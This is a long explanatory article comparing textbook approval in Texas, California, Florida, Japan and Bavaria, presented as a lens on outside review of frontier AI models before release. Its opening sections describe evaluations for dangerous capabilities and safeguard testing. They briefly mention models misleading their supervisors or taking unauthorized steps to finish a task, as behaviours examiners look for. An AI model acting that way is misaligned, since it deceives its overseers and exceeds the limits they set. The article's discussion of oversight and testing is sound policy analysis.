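# Textbook approval boards and what they show about reviewing AI before release

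## What do textbook boards do, and why compare them with AI review?

In textbook approval, a public body examines privately written schoolbooks before schools buy them or teach from them. The practice is more than a century old, and about twenty US states, Japan and most German states use some form of it. The public body may be an elected panel, an appointed panel or a ministry, and "board" here means any of these. Boards seldom write books. Publishers submit books they hope to sell, examiners read them and report, and the board decides whether to approve them. Millions of pupils then learn from the approved books.

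Governments now face a comparable task with artificial intelligence. In pre-deployment review, someone outside the company that developed an AI model examines it before the company releases it to the public. The examiner may be a government institute or a private testing organization. A model is the trained program underneath a product such as a chatbot, and reviewers focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Examiners cannot read a model from beginning to end like a book, because its abilities lie in billions of numbers that mean little on inspection. They therefore rely on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For instance, they might ask the model to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets.

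Many evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to guide an untrained person towards a biological weapon or to carry out a cyberattack. Others look for unsafe behaviour that can occur without a malicious user, such as misleading the people supervising the model or taking unauthorized steps to finish a task. Examiners also test safeguards, the measures a developer adds to prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and filters that block certain answers. They try to get past these safeguards and measure how much effort it takes. The findings need to be considered together, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker one with hardly any.

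Textbook boards mostly judge quality and content, while AI reviewers mostly judge danger. The Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 1605 FAQs* lists freedom from factual error and suitability for the grade among the conditions for approval. *Japan's History Textbook System*, by the historian and textbook author Mitani, describes Japanese criteria that require accuracy, balance and full coverage of the official curriculum. A teacher can quickly correct a wrong date in a history book, but a model that helps someone build a weapon can injure people who never used the model, and correcting it afterwards is too late for them. How well boards catch mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how well AI examiners will catch dangers.

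Textbook boards and AI reviewers are in a similar position. The maker knows the product far better than the examiner does and gains from approval, while the examiner has limited time. Makers can also change a product after approval (a post-approval change), which became a problem for textbook boards as soon as books went digital. A publishers' representative told Gewertz (2015), in *States Ceding Power Over Classroom Materials*, that state panels struggled with digital materials because they were frequently updated. Boards have dealt with such difficulties for generations and left a record of the results, whereas AI review is only a few years old. This reference makes the comparison itself and does not rely on an earlier published study, although one may exist.

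### Three arrangements

In Texas, an elected State Board of Education keeps a list of approved programs that steers what school districts, the local authorities that run public schools, buy. The Texas Education Agency's *SBOE Approved and Proposed Rejected Instructional Materials List* (2025) shows 333 approved programs in December 2025, and for the 2026–27 school year districts could spend a state entitlement of $40 per student on them. The agency tells districts that they are free to ignore the list. Under its *Certification of Provision of Instructional Materials Resource List*, they may buy products that the board has reviewed without approving or rejecting, and even products that nobody in Texas has reviewed, but the entitlement does not cover either. The *Certification* treats rejected products differently. Since the start of the 2026–27 school year, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No.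 100* has barred districts from adopting, using or spending any money on them. The ban reaches few products so far. In November 2025 the board proposed 35 for rejection and gave their publishers time to revise them.

Americans call it textbook adoption when a state puts a textbook on such an official list, whether districts must buy from the list or the state only encourages them to.

A Japanese school, by contrast, may not use a privately written book as its textbook until the education minister has authorized it. According to the education ministry, MEXT, the law defines textbooks as principal teaching materials that the minister has authorized or whose copyright the ministry owns. Schools must use such books, with an exception for high schools and special-needs education where, for example, no suitable textbook exists. Textbook authorization has applied to all Japanese schools since 1947.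 From 1904 until the post-war reforms, elementary schools had to use books that the state itself designated, so although authorization looks strict beside the Texan system, it loosened state control when it was introduced. Bavaria also requires its education ministry to authorize a textbook before schools may use it.

Berlin has no central approval, and schools there choose their own books. Some American states bar central prescription by law. The Education Commission of the States' *State Information Request Textbook Adoption Policies*, a January 2022 survey of statutes, records that Colorado's constitution forbids the legislature and the board of education to prescribe textbooks, and that Wyoming's state board may not prescribe them either. In such places, districts and schools have to judge the books themselves, and small ones may lack the staff for it. An official of the Millard district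 in rural Utah, which had 2,900 students, told Gewertz that the district preferred to stick with the state's list because it had no time for the kind of reviews larger districts do.

The arrangements differ most clearly in what schools can do with an unreviewed book. A Texas district can buy it, but a Japanese or Bavarian school cannot make it the class textbook. Berlin does not have state examiners review textbooks.

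### How many US states adopt textbooks

Simba's *2024 National Instructional Materials Adoption Scorecard and Outlook to 2028*, a market-research report published in December 2025, lists twenty adoption states, which is the most recent count.

An older count of 19 states still circulates. Gewertz reported it in February 2015 as the count of the Association of American Publishers, which had listed 22 states a few years before. The Education Commission of the States reached the same number in 2022 by going through the statutes, but Education Week (2022) reported that the publishers' count had dropped to 15 by June of that year. The two counts of 19 came from different methods, so their match is a coincidence and doesn't show that little changed between 2015 and 2022.

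Much of the difference between the counts comes from how each source defines adoption. Simba omits Georgia and Hawaii, which the 2022 survey of statutes counts as state-level adopters, and includes Indiana, Louisiana and Rhode Island, which the survey classes as local adopters. Louisiana reviews materials and promotes the good ones but leaves the choice to districts, so it could reasonably be counted as an adoption state or not. A stricter definition would bring the total below twenty.

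How strictly the lists bind districts matters more than how many lists there are. Districts in Tennessee, Rhode Island and Nevada must choose from the state's list or seek a waiver, according to *What Role Do States Play in Selecting K-12 Textbooks?*, an article by two RAND Corporation researchers for the National Association of State Boards of Education (NASBE). Rhode Island must identify at least five curricula for each core subject, and a district may apply for a waiver if at least 75% of its students meet the state's expectations and no subgroup needs targeted help. New Mexico's list is only a recommendation. California adopts books for kindergarten to grade 8 and leaves the later grades to districts, according to Schmidt's *Required Reading* (2022). *Curriculum Adoption and Implementation in California* describes even the adopted lists as advisory.

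The strength of control also varies by subject. In 2022, twelve states required districts to choose state-approved reading materials, several of them only for the youngest pupils. According to a tracker cited in *Should State Boards Have More Oversight of Curricula?* (Blad, 2026), by August 2026, 35 states either set requirements for "evidence-based" reading materials or had some oversight of what districts selected. In mathematics, by contrast, NCTQ's *State of the States* (2025), a survey by a group that campaigns on teacher quality, found that only four states required districts to select high-quality materials and 24 did not recommend any.

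These figures show the opposite of the trend Gewertz described in 2015, when Texas, California and Florida had all recently stopped requiring their districts to buy from state lists. States have since taken back some of that power, mainly over reading, and Texas has added its ban on rejected products.

An advisory list can still have great influence. Louisiana doesn't require schools to use approved materials, but it makes them easier to buy and ties teacher training to them. NCTQ reports that more than 95% of the state's schools use high-quality materials in mathematics and English. EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews curricula, warns in *State Curriculum Lists Explained* that comparisons between states can mislead, because a "mandatory" list with generous waivers may constrain districts less than its name suggests. A list's influence also depends on the size of the state's market. According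 to Schmidt, California, Florida and Texas together supplied about a quarter of publishers' revenue from school materials in the year to March 2021. Publishers write with such large buyers in mind, and the resulting books also reach pupils in states with no board.

### From curriculum standards to the classroom

All three arrangements follow the same steps, although a school or district examines the books and decides for itself where there is no central approval. The process begins before anyone writes a book, with curriculum standards that officially state what pupils must learn, such as the Essential Knowledge and Skills in Texas and the Courses of Study in Japan. Publishers plan their tables of contents around these standards, so a board shapes a textbook well before it reviews it. The standards still leave many choices about content open. Mitani describes the Japanese ones as a rough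 guideline within which an editorial committee of scholars, schoolteachers and company staff decides the actual contents.

The publisher then submits the book, and examiners check it against the standards and the board's other criteria. In Texas, members of the state board appoint the examiners, while in Japan ministry specialists share the work with outside teachers and academics. Boards commonly review different subjects in different years, and the approval cycle is the number of years between reviews of a subject's textbooks.

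The board makes the decision and need not follow the advice it receives. In November 2026 the Texas board approved two sets of fine arts materials that the state's education commissioner had not recommended, after music teachers testified in favour of several of the products. Teach the Vote, a Texas educators' association blog, reported this in *SBOE wraps up 2026 with action on instructional materials, mathematics standards*. Advice carries more weight in Japan, where the minister formally decides on the recommendation of an advisory council but, by Mitani's account, rarely overturns it.

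Approval makes a book available, but someone local still has to choose it. American districts usually do this for their own schools. In Japan, the English word "adoption" refers to this later choice among authorized books, though "local selection" is clearer. Public elementary and junior high schools belong to selection districts, of which there were 582 in 2011, and all the schools in a district use the same book for a given subject. High schools and private schools choose their own books. The Japanese ministry approved seven of the eight junior high school history books that publishers submitted in 2010, so the local bodies had several to choose from.

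The last step is classroom use, where a board can quickly lose influence. Japanese teachers may add their own materials, but schools expect them to follow the textbook's order and content. In the United States, research cited in NASBE's article found that only a third of teachers regularly used a textbook chosen from a state list with little or no modification. The others altered it heavily, combined several books or wrote their own lessons. Most states would also have trouble noticing these changes, since NCTQ found only 13 that publish, or make districts publish, which curricula their schools use.

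## How does a US state review a textbook?

The Texas Legislature rewrote the state's textbook review rules in 1995 and 2023, so Texas shows how a review works and what changes when lawmakers redesign it. California and Florida follow similar steps, but different people make the decision.

### One book's path through Texas in 2002

The House Research Organization's *Textbook Selection* (2002), a report for members of the Texas House of Representatives, describes the older process while a batch of social studies books was going through it. In November 1999 the education commissioner, who heads the Texas Education Agency, gave the State Board of Education a draft proclamation, or public call for bids. The board issued the final version in March 2000, 32 months before its planned vote on the books in November 2002. The rules required at least 24 months. Publishers had until December 2001 to say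 they would bid and until late April 2002 to deliver samples. Pupils would get the books in the 2003–04 school year.

Examiners were to read the books over the summer. Most were teachers nominated by school districts, and the commissioner appointed them with the board's consent. They checked each book against the state's curriculum standards and listed any factual errors they found. The agency could also hire outside specialists to look for errors, and in 2001 it gave Texas A&M University an $80,000 contract to check science books.

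The check against the standards was close to mechanical. The Texas Education Agency's *Proclamation 2004 State Review Panel Handbook* (2006), written for examiners of mathematics books, explains how agency staff split each standard into "student expectations" and then into smaller parts called breakouts. For each breakout, the examiner marked on the evaluation form whether the book addressed it. A book that missed one breakout got no credit for the whole expectation. If an expectation joined two topics with "and", the book had to cover both; if it used "or", one was enough. Where the standard required pupils to use a formula, a lesson that only defined it did not count. With rules this specific, the three or four people likely to read a book had a good chance of agreeing. But they recorded only whether a topic appeared, so a dull or confusing lesson could pass as easily as a good one.

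The same handbook lists rules limiting examiners' ties to publishers. Examiners could not have worked for a participating publisher, taken money from one or owned a share in one during the previous three years. They could not accept even a meal from a publisher. Publishers could not contact examiners from the time the agency first approached them until they had made their recommendations. This rule did not cover board members, and examiners could still ask them for advice.

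After the examiners reported, the commissioner issued a preliminary recommendation and the publisher had ten days to respond. The publisher could point to pages where the book already covered a standard, write new content for the standards it had missed, or withdraw. Examiners then read the new content and could change a "no" to a "yes". Meanwhile, any Texas resident could read the samples at one of 20 regional centres, send in written comments and testify at a public hearing in September. A publisher that disputed an alleged error could argue its case before the commissioner at a "show cause" hearing. The commissioner's final report to the board listed the changes publishers had agreed to make, but the board did not have to follow its recommendations.

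After the November vote, publishers had until the following May to make their corrections, and the agency checked the books again when they arrived at schools. If it found an error that the publisher had promised to fix, the board could impose a penalty. The board needed this last check because it had voted on samples and publishers' promises, before the final books existed.

### The three tests of 1995

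Until 1995 the board could choose the books it considered "most acceptable for use in the schools" and could weigh literary merit, authorship, price and "other relevant matters". Its choices caused repeated disputes, including one over which words belonged in dictionaries. Senator Ratliff's original 1995 bill would have taken textbook selection away from the board. The legislature let the board keep the job but allowed it to judge only whether a book covered the curriculum standards, was free from factual error, and met physical specifications.

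A book that passed all three tests, including coverage of every element of the standards for its subject and grade, went on a "conforming" list. One that covered at least half of the elements, but not all, and passed the other two tests went on a "nonconforming" list. The board had to reject all other books. Districts could order from either list at the state's expense, but the House Research Organization found that they generally took only conforming books, because the state examinations tested the same objectives, so a place on the nonconforming list was worth much less to a publisher.

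Districts could also buy books that were on neither list. According to the House report, the state would pay up to 70% of the cost of such a book. The agency's handbook, which quotes the statute, limits this payment to "enrichment" subjects such as health, fine arts and foreign languages. The handbook is probably right, because the House report also records supporters of the board saying that districts could still buy a rejected science textbook "at their own expense", and science was not an enrichment subject.

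Within about a year, the board tried to widen the tests. In July 1996 it adopted a rule setting general content requirements for textbooks, on condition that the attorney general found the rule lawful. Morales (1996) found it unlawful in *Opinion No. DM-424*. He reasoned that a state agency has only the powers the legislature gives it, and that by spelling out the grounds for listing or rejecting a book, the legislature had ruled out any others.

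This reading faced two serious objections. First, another part of the education code required the board to foster the teaching of American and Texan history and the free enterprise system "in the adoption of textbooks", which sounds like a content requirement. Morales treated the passage as guidance for writing the curriculum. Second, some legislators had written that they never meant to take away the board's power over content. He set their letters aside because what legislators say after passing a law does not count as evidence of its meaning. He relied instead on the history of the bill, from which the legislature had dropped a proposed ban on derogatory racial language in textbooks.

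Ten years later the board regained some authority. Education Week (2006) reported that many people had seen the 1995 law as an attempt to curb the board's ideological influence, but board member Terri Leo argued that content standards were a democratic check on authors and editors. At her request, a later attorney general reconsidered the question. In *Opinion No. GA-0456*, Abbott (2006) agreed that the board could not exceed its statutory powers, but he counted fostering history and free enterprise among those powers, so the board could consider whether a book fostered them.

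Abbott also disagreed with Morales about the free extras that many publishers gave districts with their textbooks. Morales had concluded that these lay outside the board's authority and that publishers could decide what to submit. Abbott told the board that it could write a reasonable rule defining which materials counted as part of a textbook, but the question stayed open until it did.

The three tests had always left the board some discretion, because someone had to interpret the standards. One reading standard required texts in which "most" of the words could be sounded out. Agency staff told publishers this meant at least 51%. But when the board reviewed the finished books in 2000, it decided on 80%, and publishers added passages at no extra cost to the state.

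### The law of 2023 and the new process

Senate Bill 6 of 2011 merged the two lists into one for materials that covered at least half of the standards. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1605* (2023) gives the board more room to judge content than the 1995 law did. The board must still find that a book is free from factual error, but it must also find it "suitable for the subject and grade level", which is a much looser test than any in the 1995 law. The board decides what percentage of the standards a full course has to cover, and it may refuse obscene or harmful content. Books that teach young children to read may not use three-cueing, a method that encourages children to work out words from context without sounding them out.

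The Texas Education Agency's *Instructional Materials Review and Approval (IMRA) Process* (2026) sets out the new process in 58 steps. The first twelve concern rubrics, the scoring guides that examiners use. Agency staff draft a quality rubric for each subject, revise it after focus groups and public comment, and submit it to the board. Under the 2023 law, a rubric takes effect unless the board rejects it within 90 days. A separate suitability rubric helps examiners identify content that breaks state laws or rules. The quality rubric is the largest change in what the review measures, because examiners in 2006 had none.

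The agency now calls for submissions every year and must be able to review at least 200 products in that time. It published the call for the 2026 round in September 2025, about fourteen months before the board voted. If it receives more products than it can handle, it starts with those the board has demanded to see and those written for newly revised standards. It then takes openly licensed materials, which anyone may copy and adapt, followed by the products with the largest market share. A publisher whose product isn't selected must apply again in a later round.

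Board members have more say than before over who examines the books. Teachers and others apply to become quality examiners, and agency staff rate the applications, but board members then have two weeks to change the rankings or veto applicants. Board members also nominate the suitability examiners and rank them in order of preference. Because elected officials choose the people who look for prohibited content, the suitability findings could be less independent than the quality scores. Examiners are paid, and the ban on contact with publishers still applies.

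Publishers can follow the examiners' comments on an online dashboard and reply during the review. After the review, they may add content to cover missing standards only if the original version reached at least 75% of the coverage required for approval. This prevents a publisher from submitting half a course and relying on the examiners to identify what is missing. Publishers may also appeal the scores on up to a quarter of the quality indicators and revise any passage an examiner flagged as unsuitable.

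The commissioner then makes a recommendation and the board votes. It can approve a product on condition that the publisher finishes the promised revisions, propose to reject it, or take no action. The agency checks the revisions of approved products, and the board votes again to confirm them. If the board proposes rejection, the publisher gets at least 45 days to submit a revised version, which examiners read before the final vote. A publisher may enter a rejected product in a later round.

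The 2023 law also changed how funding depends on approval. In 2002 the state bought listed books for districts. Now each district gets a general allotment as well as the $40 entitlement for approved products, and it can claim up to $20 more per student to print and ship the state's own openly licensed materials. Districts can also skip the usual purchasing procedures for approved products. A teacher who uses only approved materials, and follows them faithfully, is protected from discipline over certain complaints about the content, such as a claim that a lesson promoted religion.

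In return, publishers must offer Texas the lowest price they charge anywhere in the United States and sign an affidavit that the product contains no factual errors. Approval does not guarantee sales, since the Texas Education Agency's *Release of RFIM for IMRA Cycle 2026* (2025) describes the resulting agreement as a "zero-dollar contract".

### The first three rounds

The 2024 round covered mathematics for all grades and reading for the elementary years. It left 95 programs on the approved list, a figure calculated by subtracting the next year's additions from the later total. According to the Texas State Board of Education's *Previous Cycle*, publishers were still changing their products in response to public testimony until 5 p.m. on Wednesday, 20 November. The board received the report of those changes that Friday, which left very little time to examine them.

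In November 2025 the board added 238 programs, but the choice of courses was narrower than that total implies. The Texas Education Agency classed 129 as supplemental mathematics products. Most of these cover only some of the standards for a grade and accompany a main course. The other 109 were main courses or parts of them, including 19 from Bluebonnet Learning, the state's own series.

The board proposed to reject 35 products that month, and its minutes (Texas State Board of Education, 2025) record a motion to give the publishers 45 days from 22 November. Examiners were to read the revised versions the following summer, and the board returned to the 2025 products in November 2026, a year after its first vote. The process document approved in January 2026 sets April as the target for a final vote, which would shorten the wait considerably.

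The 2026 round added fine arts and some career and technical courses, but the criteria were still unsettled. Every product on the Texas State Board of Education's *IMRA List of SBOE-Approved Instructional Materials* (2026), published in March, had met 100% of the applicable standards. Teach the Vote reported that board members discussed at length in November what percentage they should accept. Publishers facing rejection have until 4 January 2027 to submit revisions. Seven newly elected members, who did not take part in the first vote, join the board that month and will help make the final decisions.

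### California and Florida

In California, an appointed board, rather than an elected one, decides which textbooks to adopt. According to the House Research Organization, in 2002 the governor appointed all 11 members, ten for four years and a student member for one. As in Texas, the board also sets policy on curriculum standards. California divides the examiners into panels of teachers and panels of subject experts. In 2002, Texas asked the same panel to check coverage and find errors, and university specialists took part only when the agency chose to hire them.

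In Florida in 2002, the education commissioner appointed a ten-member committee to review textbooks, choosing from people nominated by school officials, professional associations and civic organizations. The commissioner then formally adopted the books the committee recommended. This made it clear who was responsible for a decision, but that official had also chosen the advisers.

Critics of the Texas board wanted something similar. They argued in the House report that the commissioner should decide which books to list, after a review by agency staff and university faculty, because board members were rejecting books for reasons the law did not recognize. They also said that late demands for changes hurt small publishers most, and that only about five large ones could still afford to compete in Texas. The board's supporters thought an elected body gave the public a larger part in the review.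 They said members of the public had submitted corrections that improved the science books, which the agency and its teacher panels had not checked well enough. Both sides had a point, since the supporters mainly worried about missed errors and the critics about decisions that went beyond the criteria.

The consequences of rejection have also changed. In California and Florida, where the lists no longer bind districts, a rejected publisher loses an official endorsement but can still sell to schools. Texas now bans districts from using products that its board has rejected. As late as 2025, no law expressly stopped them from doing so, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of House Bill 100, which introduced the ban.

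| System | Who appoints | Who examines | Who decides | What a refusal costs the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2002 | Commissioner appoints examiners with the board's consent | Panels of mostly teachers, sometimes with university experts | Elected board | Full state payment; districts could still buy the book themselves |
| Texas, 2026 | Board members rank or veto quality examiners and nominate suitability examiners | Separate quality and suitability examiners | Elected board | All sales to public schools if rejected; access to the $40 entitlement if the board takes no action |
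| California | Governor appoints the board | Separate panels of teachers and subject experts | Appointed board, for kindergarten to grade 8 | A place on an advisory list |
| Florida, 2002 | Commissioner appoints the committee from nominees | Ten-member committee | Commissioner | A place on the state list, which districts no longer have to buy from |

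## How do Japan and Germany authorize textbooks?

Schools in Japan and Bavaria may use only authorized textbooks, so a refusal shuts the publisher out of the market. The rules therefore set out in detail who examines a book and how the publisher can answer criticism. Japan examines every privately written textbook centrally. Germany's sixteen states make their own rules, and several exempt most or all books from a full examination.

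### The route through the Japanese ministry

MEXT's *Procedures up to the Use of Textbooks* outlines the process. A private publisher writes a book to fit the Courses of Study and the ministry's authorization standards, then applies for authorization. The ministry's textbook specialists study the book, an advisory council deliberates and reports, and the minister decides based on that report. Local selection takes place the following year. High school books that the ministry examined in fiscal 2025 (April 2025 to March 2026) will reach classrooms in April 2027. Elementary and junior high schools normally change their books every four years.

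MEXT's *教科用図書検定規則実施細則の改正の概要（報告）* (2026) reproduces the detailed implementing rules as amended for April 2026. The publisher must list everyone who helped write or edit the book, but the copy it submits for examination conceals who they are. The cover is white and shows only the type of school, subject, grade and volume. The book's title, its authors' names and the publisher's name and logo must not appear anywhere in the copy. This should make it harder to favour an established company, although a specialist who has read earlier editions may still recognize the book.

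The specialists are full-time officials whom the ministry appoints for their experience in university teaching or similar work, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Textbook Examination Procedure*. The council consists of university professors and schoolteachers, and the ministry can add members with special knowledge when a book requires it. Both groups apply the same standards. A textbook must cover everything in the Courses of Study, and any other material must be clearly labelled and kept outside the main text. The book must suit the pupils' stage of development, treat politics and religion impartially and balance its topics. It must contain no errors or contradictions, and no wording that pupils could misunderstand or find too difficult.

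The specialists write their findings as a numbered list. MEXT's *調査意見書* (2024), their report on a junior high history book, gives the page, the passage, the complaint and the standard the passage breaks for each finding. One entry concerns a wrong range of years for the second century BC, and another concerns the scale of a model of the ancient capital at Nara. Several concern only the book's inconsistent use of its own symbols for national treasures and world heritage sites.

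The council's written opinions to the publisher take the same form. A list that MEXT (2024) published, apparently for the same book, also fills seven sheets, and its first ten entries refer to the same ten places. The council seems to have passed on the specialists' comments with little change. We can't tell from one book how often that happens, but it suggests that the ministry's staff may have more influence than the formal order of steps implies.

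The publisher then has 35 days to submit a table that sets each criticized passage beside its replacement. If it sends no table, the book fails automatically. The publisher can also object to an opinion, and the ministry must answer within 20 days. If the ministry rejects the objection, the publisher has seven days to make the change. Before refusing a book, the ministry must give the publisher its reasons and consider any rebuttal.

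Until the ministry announces the results for the whole year, the ministry and the publisher must keep the book and their correspondence about it from outsiders. If a publisher lets information out and seriously disrupts the review, the ministry can refuse the book for that reason alone. The rule even covers a publisher that resubmits a refused book and meanwhile stirs up public argument over whether the refusal was right. Texas, by contrast, invites residents to read the samples and testify before the board votes. The Japanese rules protect examiners from lobbying, but they also prevent outside historians or scientists from pointing out a mistake while the publisher could still easily correct it.

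After authorization, the publisher produces sample copies for local selection. Boards of education and school principals then report how many copies of the chosen books they need, and the minister tells each publisher what to print. The national government pays for the books that pupils use during compulsory education.

### When the ministry refuses a book

The implementing rules distinguish two serious kinds of failure. A book may have grave defects in its basic structure, or in a whole unit or chapter, that revision could hardly repair, or it may have an "extremely large" number of defects. The rules do not specify how many defects per page that means.

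The distinction determines how long the publisher must wait to resubmit. If an elementary or junior high book fails for either of these reasons, or has failed on resubmission, the publisher cannot submit it again until 1 to 10 June of the next fiscal year. Publishers can resubmit other refused books for these schools within 70 days of the notice, which may allow the books to pass in the same year. Publishers of high school books always have to wait until the following June.

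According to MEXT's *令和元年度教科用図書検定結果の概要* (2020), a summary of the results for fiscal 2019, the ministry refused four junior high books that year, two in history and two in technology. One technology book was resubmitted within the year and passed, but the other three had to wait.

Two refusals from fiscal 2025 show what the ministry means by a defect of structure. MEXT (2026) refused a high school history book because it was almost identical to a junior high textbook that had passed in fiscal 2023. By law, high school education must build on junior high education, and the two curricula differ, so correcting individual sentences would not have helped. MEXT's *検定審査不合格となるべき理由書* (2026), a statement of reasons for refusal, found that a world history book contained too few historical sources. The curriculum requires pupils to learn to find and compare information in such sources, and the ministry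 concluded that they could hardly do so with this book. A reader could check the first finding by comparing the two books, but the second depends much more on the examiners' judgement of how many sources are enough.

### The Jiyusha history book

The best-documented refusal of a textbook for having too many defects is that of a junior high history book in fiscal 2019. MEXT's *検定審査不合格となるべき理由書* (2020) identifies the book only as number 31-31, but its contents and the ground for refusal match Jiyusha's textbook. The ministry found "extremely many" defects and listed them on 43 sheets. The first 200 entries fill 21 sheets and cover the book up to page 115, or about 1.7 defects per page. At the same number of entries per sheet, the full list would have roughly 400.

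Some of the mistakes were plain. The book placed the "five kings of Wa", early Japanese rulers known from Chinese records, in the wrong century. It credited the first Ashikaga shogun, Takauji, with achievements of the third, Yoshimitsu, and misspelled the title of one of Japan's oldest chronicles. Other mistakes were trivial, such as omitting the national treasure symbol from a photograph of a bronze bell. Some objections concerned the book's view of history. For example, the ministry objected to a sentence calling the imperial house the world's oldest dynasty, continuing "from the age of myth", because pupils might take the myths for fact.

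Most of the complaints concerned wording. Of the first 28 entries, 24 cite the rule against expressions that pupils might misunderstand or find hard to understand, and four cite the rule on accuracy. An examiner can apply the wording rule strictly or leniently, since almost any short account of a complicated event could mislead somebody. The length of the list therefore depends on both the quality of the book and how strictly the examiners applied the rule. To find out whether they were stricter with this book than with others, someone would have to compare how the ministry treated similar passages in rival books, including passages it let stand.

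Jiyusha's book eventually passed. In fiscal 2020 publishers resubmitted two junior high social studies books, and the ministry authorized one and refused the other. The authorized book was evidently Jiyusha's, because it appears in Ikoma City's *令和４年度使用中学校教科用図書調査研究報告書*, a comparison of junior high textbooks for use in 2022. MEXT's *検定審査不合格となるべき理由書* (2021) shows that the other was also a history book, and that it failed again because it had too many defects and its structure favoured certain periods and topics.

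By then most schools had probably made their choice. Local bodies had selected history books in 2020 for the following four years, before the ministry authorized Jiyusha's. In Ikoma all eight schools preferred to keep their current book. Jiyusha's late arrival was not necessarily the reason, because the city's reviewers also criticized its book for one-sided source material and noted that it called the Pacific War the "Greater East Asia War". But a publisher that misses the main selection round has to persuade schools to replace books they have just begun to use, so a one-year bar can keep its book out of schools for much of a four-year cycle.

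### What a 99% pass rate can show

Japan rarely refuses a textbook. MEXT's *令和６年度教科用図書検定結果の概要* reports that 253 of 254 books passed in fiscal 2024. The exception was a junior high technology book that its publisher had resubmitted after an earlier refusal, according to MEXT's *教科書検定実施結果*, a table of results since fiscal 2020. In fiscal 2025 the ministry authorized 220 of 224 books, according to MEXT's *令和７年度教科用図書検定結果の概要*. An earlier table, MEXT's *教科書検定実施結果* (2020), shows that all 237 books passed in fiscal 2016. The pass rate was unusually low in fiscal 2019. Of the 114 books that publishers submitted at the start of that year, 105 passed, four failed and publishers withdrew five.

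These figures can make the examiners look more lenient than they are, because the ministry counts a book as a pass after the publisher has revised it. The history book with seven sheets of opinions is from fiscal 2023, when all 22 junior high social studies books passed, and the ministry counted it the same way as a book that needed no changes. Publishers also know the standards in advance and write to meet them, and a company that expects to fail can withdraw or not apply.

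A pass rate of 99% could come from a careless examiner or from a strict one whose demands publishers always met. To tell which, one would need the lists of corrections and an independent count of the mistakes that remained in the authorized books.

The rate does show that the ministry exerts its influence mainly through revision and through what publishers do before they apply. But the overall rate hides differences between subjects. In fiscal 2025, all 55 mathematics books and all 41 foreign-language books passed, while all four failures were among the 16 high school history books. The failure rate was therefore 25% in high school history, compared with less than 2% overall. Sixteen books are too few to establish a trend, and none of the previous year's 11 high school history books failed.

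### Bavaria's two examiners

German authorities have controlled schoolbooks for even longer. A Prussian regulation of 1763 allowed country schools to use only books that the church authorities had approved. The states have been responsible for approval since 1949. Stöber (2010) compared their procedures in *Schulbuchzulassung in Deutschland* and thought Bavaria's examination was perhaps the most extensive in the country.

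As Stöber described it, a Bavarian publisher sent the education ministry two copies of a book for each type of school where it hoped to sell the book. After a quick check of the application, the ministry appointed two examiners from a pool of highly qualified teachers, usually a younger and an older one from different parts of the state. They had six weeks to write reports of 10 to 20 pages, and the publisher paid them an allowance.

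Each examiner could recommend approval, approval after very small changes, or rejection. Deleting a sentence or replacing a passage counted as a small change. If a book needed more than that, the examiner had to recommend rejection, even if the publisher could have fixed it later. The Bavarian ministry checked the criticisms, decided between the examiners where they disagreed, and sent the publisher both reports without the examiners' names. In Japan, by contrast, examiners aren't told whose book they are reading. Bavaria's arrangement protects the teachers who act as examiners from an angry publisher, but it doesn't stop them from favouring a publisher they know.

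A second examiner can catch what the first overlooks. The two may also disagree, less usefully, about what the criteria mean, because the 13 pages of general criteria used words such as "appropriate" and left examiners to interpret them. Stöber saw this vagueness as one source of conflict between examiners and with publishers. The ministry had recently added a warning that examiners should not lecture authors on their subject, probably in response to complaints about schoolmasterly reports.

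Bavaria has kept this system. Its current rules are in the Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Unterricht und Kultus' *Verordnung über die Zulassung von Lernmitteln* (2008), a regulation that the education ministry last amended in July 2025. It still normally provides for two experts, and now also covers digital textbooks. A book must comply with the law and the curriculum, suit the pupils' age and type of school, and contain no unnecessary advertising. Religious communities must agree to books for religious education. A newer condition forbids spellings that use an asterisk, colon or similar sign inside a word to include all genders. Examiners can apply this condition with almost no interpretation, but it concerns a political choice about language, not the book's accuracy.

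The ministry's web page *Lernmittel* (2026) confirms that workbooks need approval too. It also says the procedure guarantees the quality of the materials, but two teachers can't guarantee that. Stöber argued that neither examiners nor authors could be experts on every topic in a schoolbook, and that publishers could only come close to eliminating errors.

### Approval on the publisher's word

In 2007, Baden-Württemberg introduced a simplified procedure for most subjects. The publisher declares in writing that the book meets the curriculum and all other rules, and supplies two printed copies and details of the book. No examiner reads it before approval. An official told Stöber that the state institute in charge checked every twelfth volume.

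The state kept the full examination for history, geography, politics, economics and ethics. In these subjects an outside examiner with special training read the book, and the publisher could be required to correct mistakes before printing. Under the simplified procedure the institute could require corrections only for the next reprint, when pupils would already have the faulty edition. The change saved considerable work. The institute had carried out 389 examinations in 2005, before the change, and later reported that its workload had fallen.

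Checking one volume in twelve gives a publisher some reason to be honest. If the institute had picked volumes at random, a single faulty book would have had about an 8% chance of being checked, but a publisher with six volumes would have had a 41% chance of at least one check. The deterrent is weaker for a small company with one book and little reputation to lose. It also depends on the penalty, and having to make a correction at the next reprint is a mild one.

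Rhineland-Palatinate has since adopted a similar division. In 2010 it sent every textbook through a full examination. The Ministerium für Bildung Rheinland-Pfalz's guide for publishers, *Handreichung für Anbieterinnen und Anbieter von Lernmitteln zur neuen Verwaltungsvorschrift* (2025), explains the rules in force since January 2025. Examiners now routinely read only textbooks in geography, history, social studies, religion, philosophy and ethics. Other subjects go through the simplified procedure, which is free and usually takes less than the four months allowed for a full examination.

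The guide describes several ways a book can lose the benefit of the simplified procedure. The ministry spot-checks publishers' declarations and can order a full examination if it finds a problem or receives a tip about a false statement. Teachers can report faults they notice in class, and a book that fails the resulting examination can lose its approval. These reports let the ministry draw on the experience of people who use the book every day, which a review before publication cannot do. But teachers have to take the trouble to complain, and pupils may have learned from the faulty pages before they do.

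Before the ministry decides, publishers in the full procedure may respond to the faults that examiners find. The ministry normally charges €110 for administration plus €150 to €290 for each report, depending on the price of the book. With the usual two reports, a publisher pays €410 to €690 in total for one type of school.

The states that divide subjects in this way reserve full examination for those in which a book could influence pupils' political or moral views, regardless of how common mistakes are in each subject. An error in a physics book may be just as wrong as one in a history book, and easier to prove. The division is sensible if the state mainly wants to prevent indoctrination, but it gives little protection against bad mathematics.

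### States without central approval

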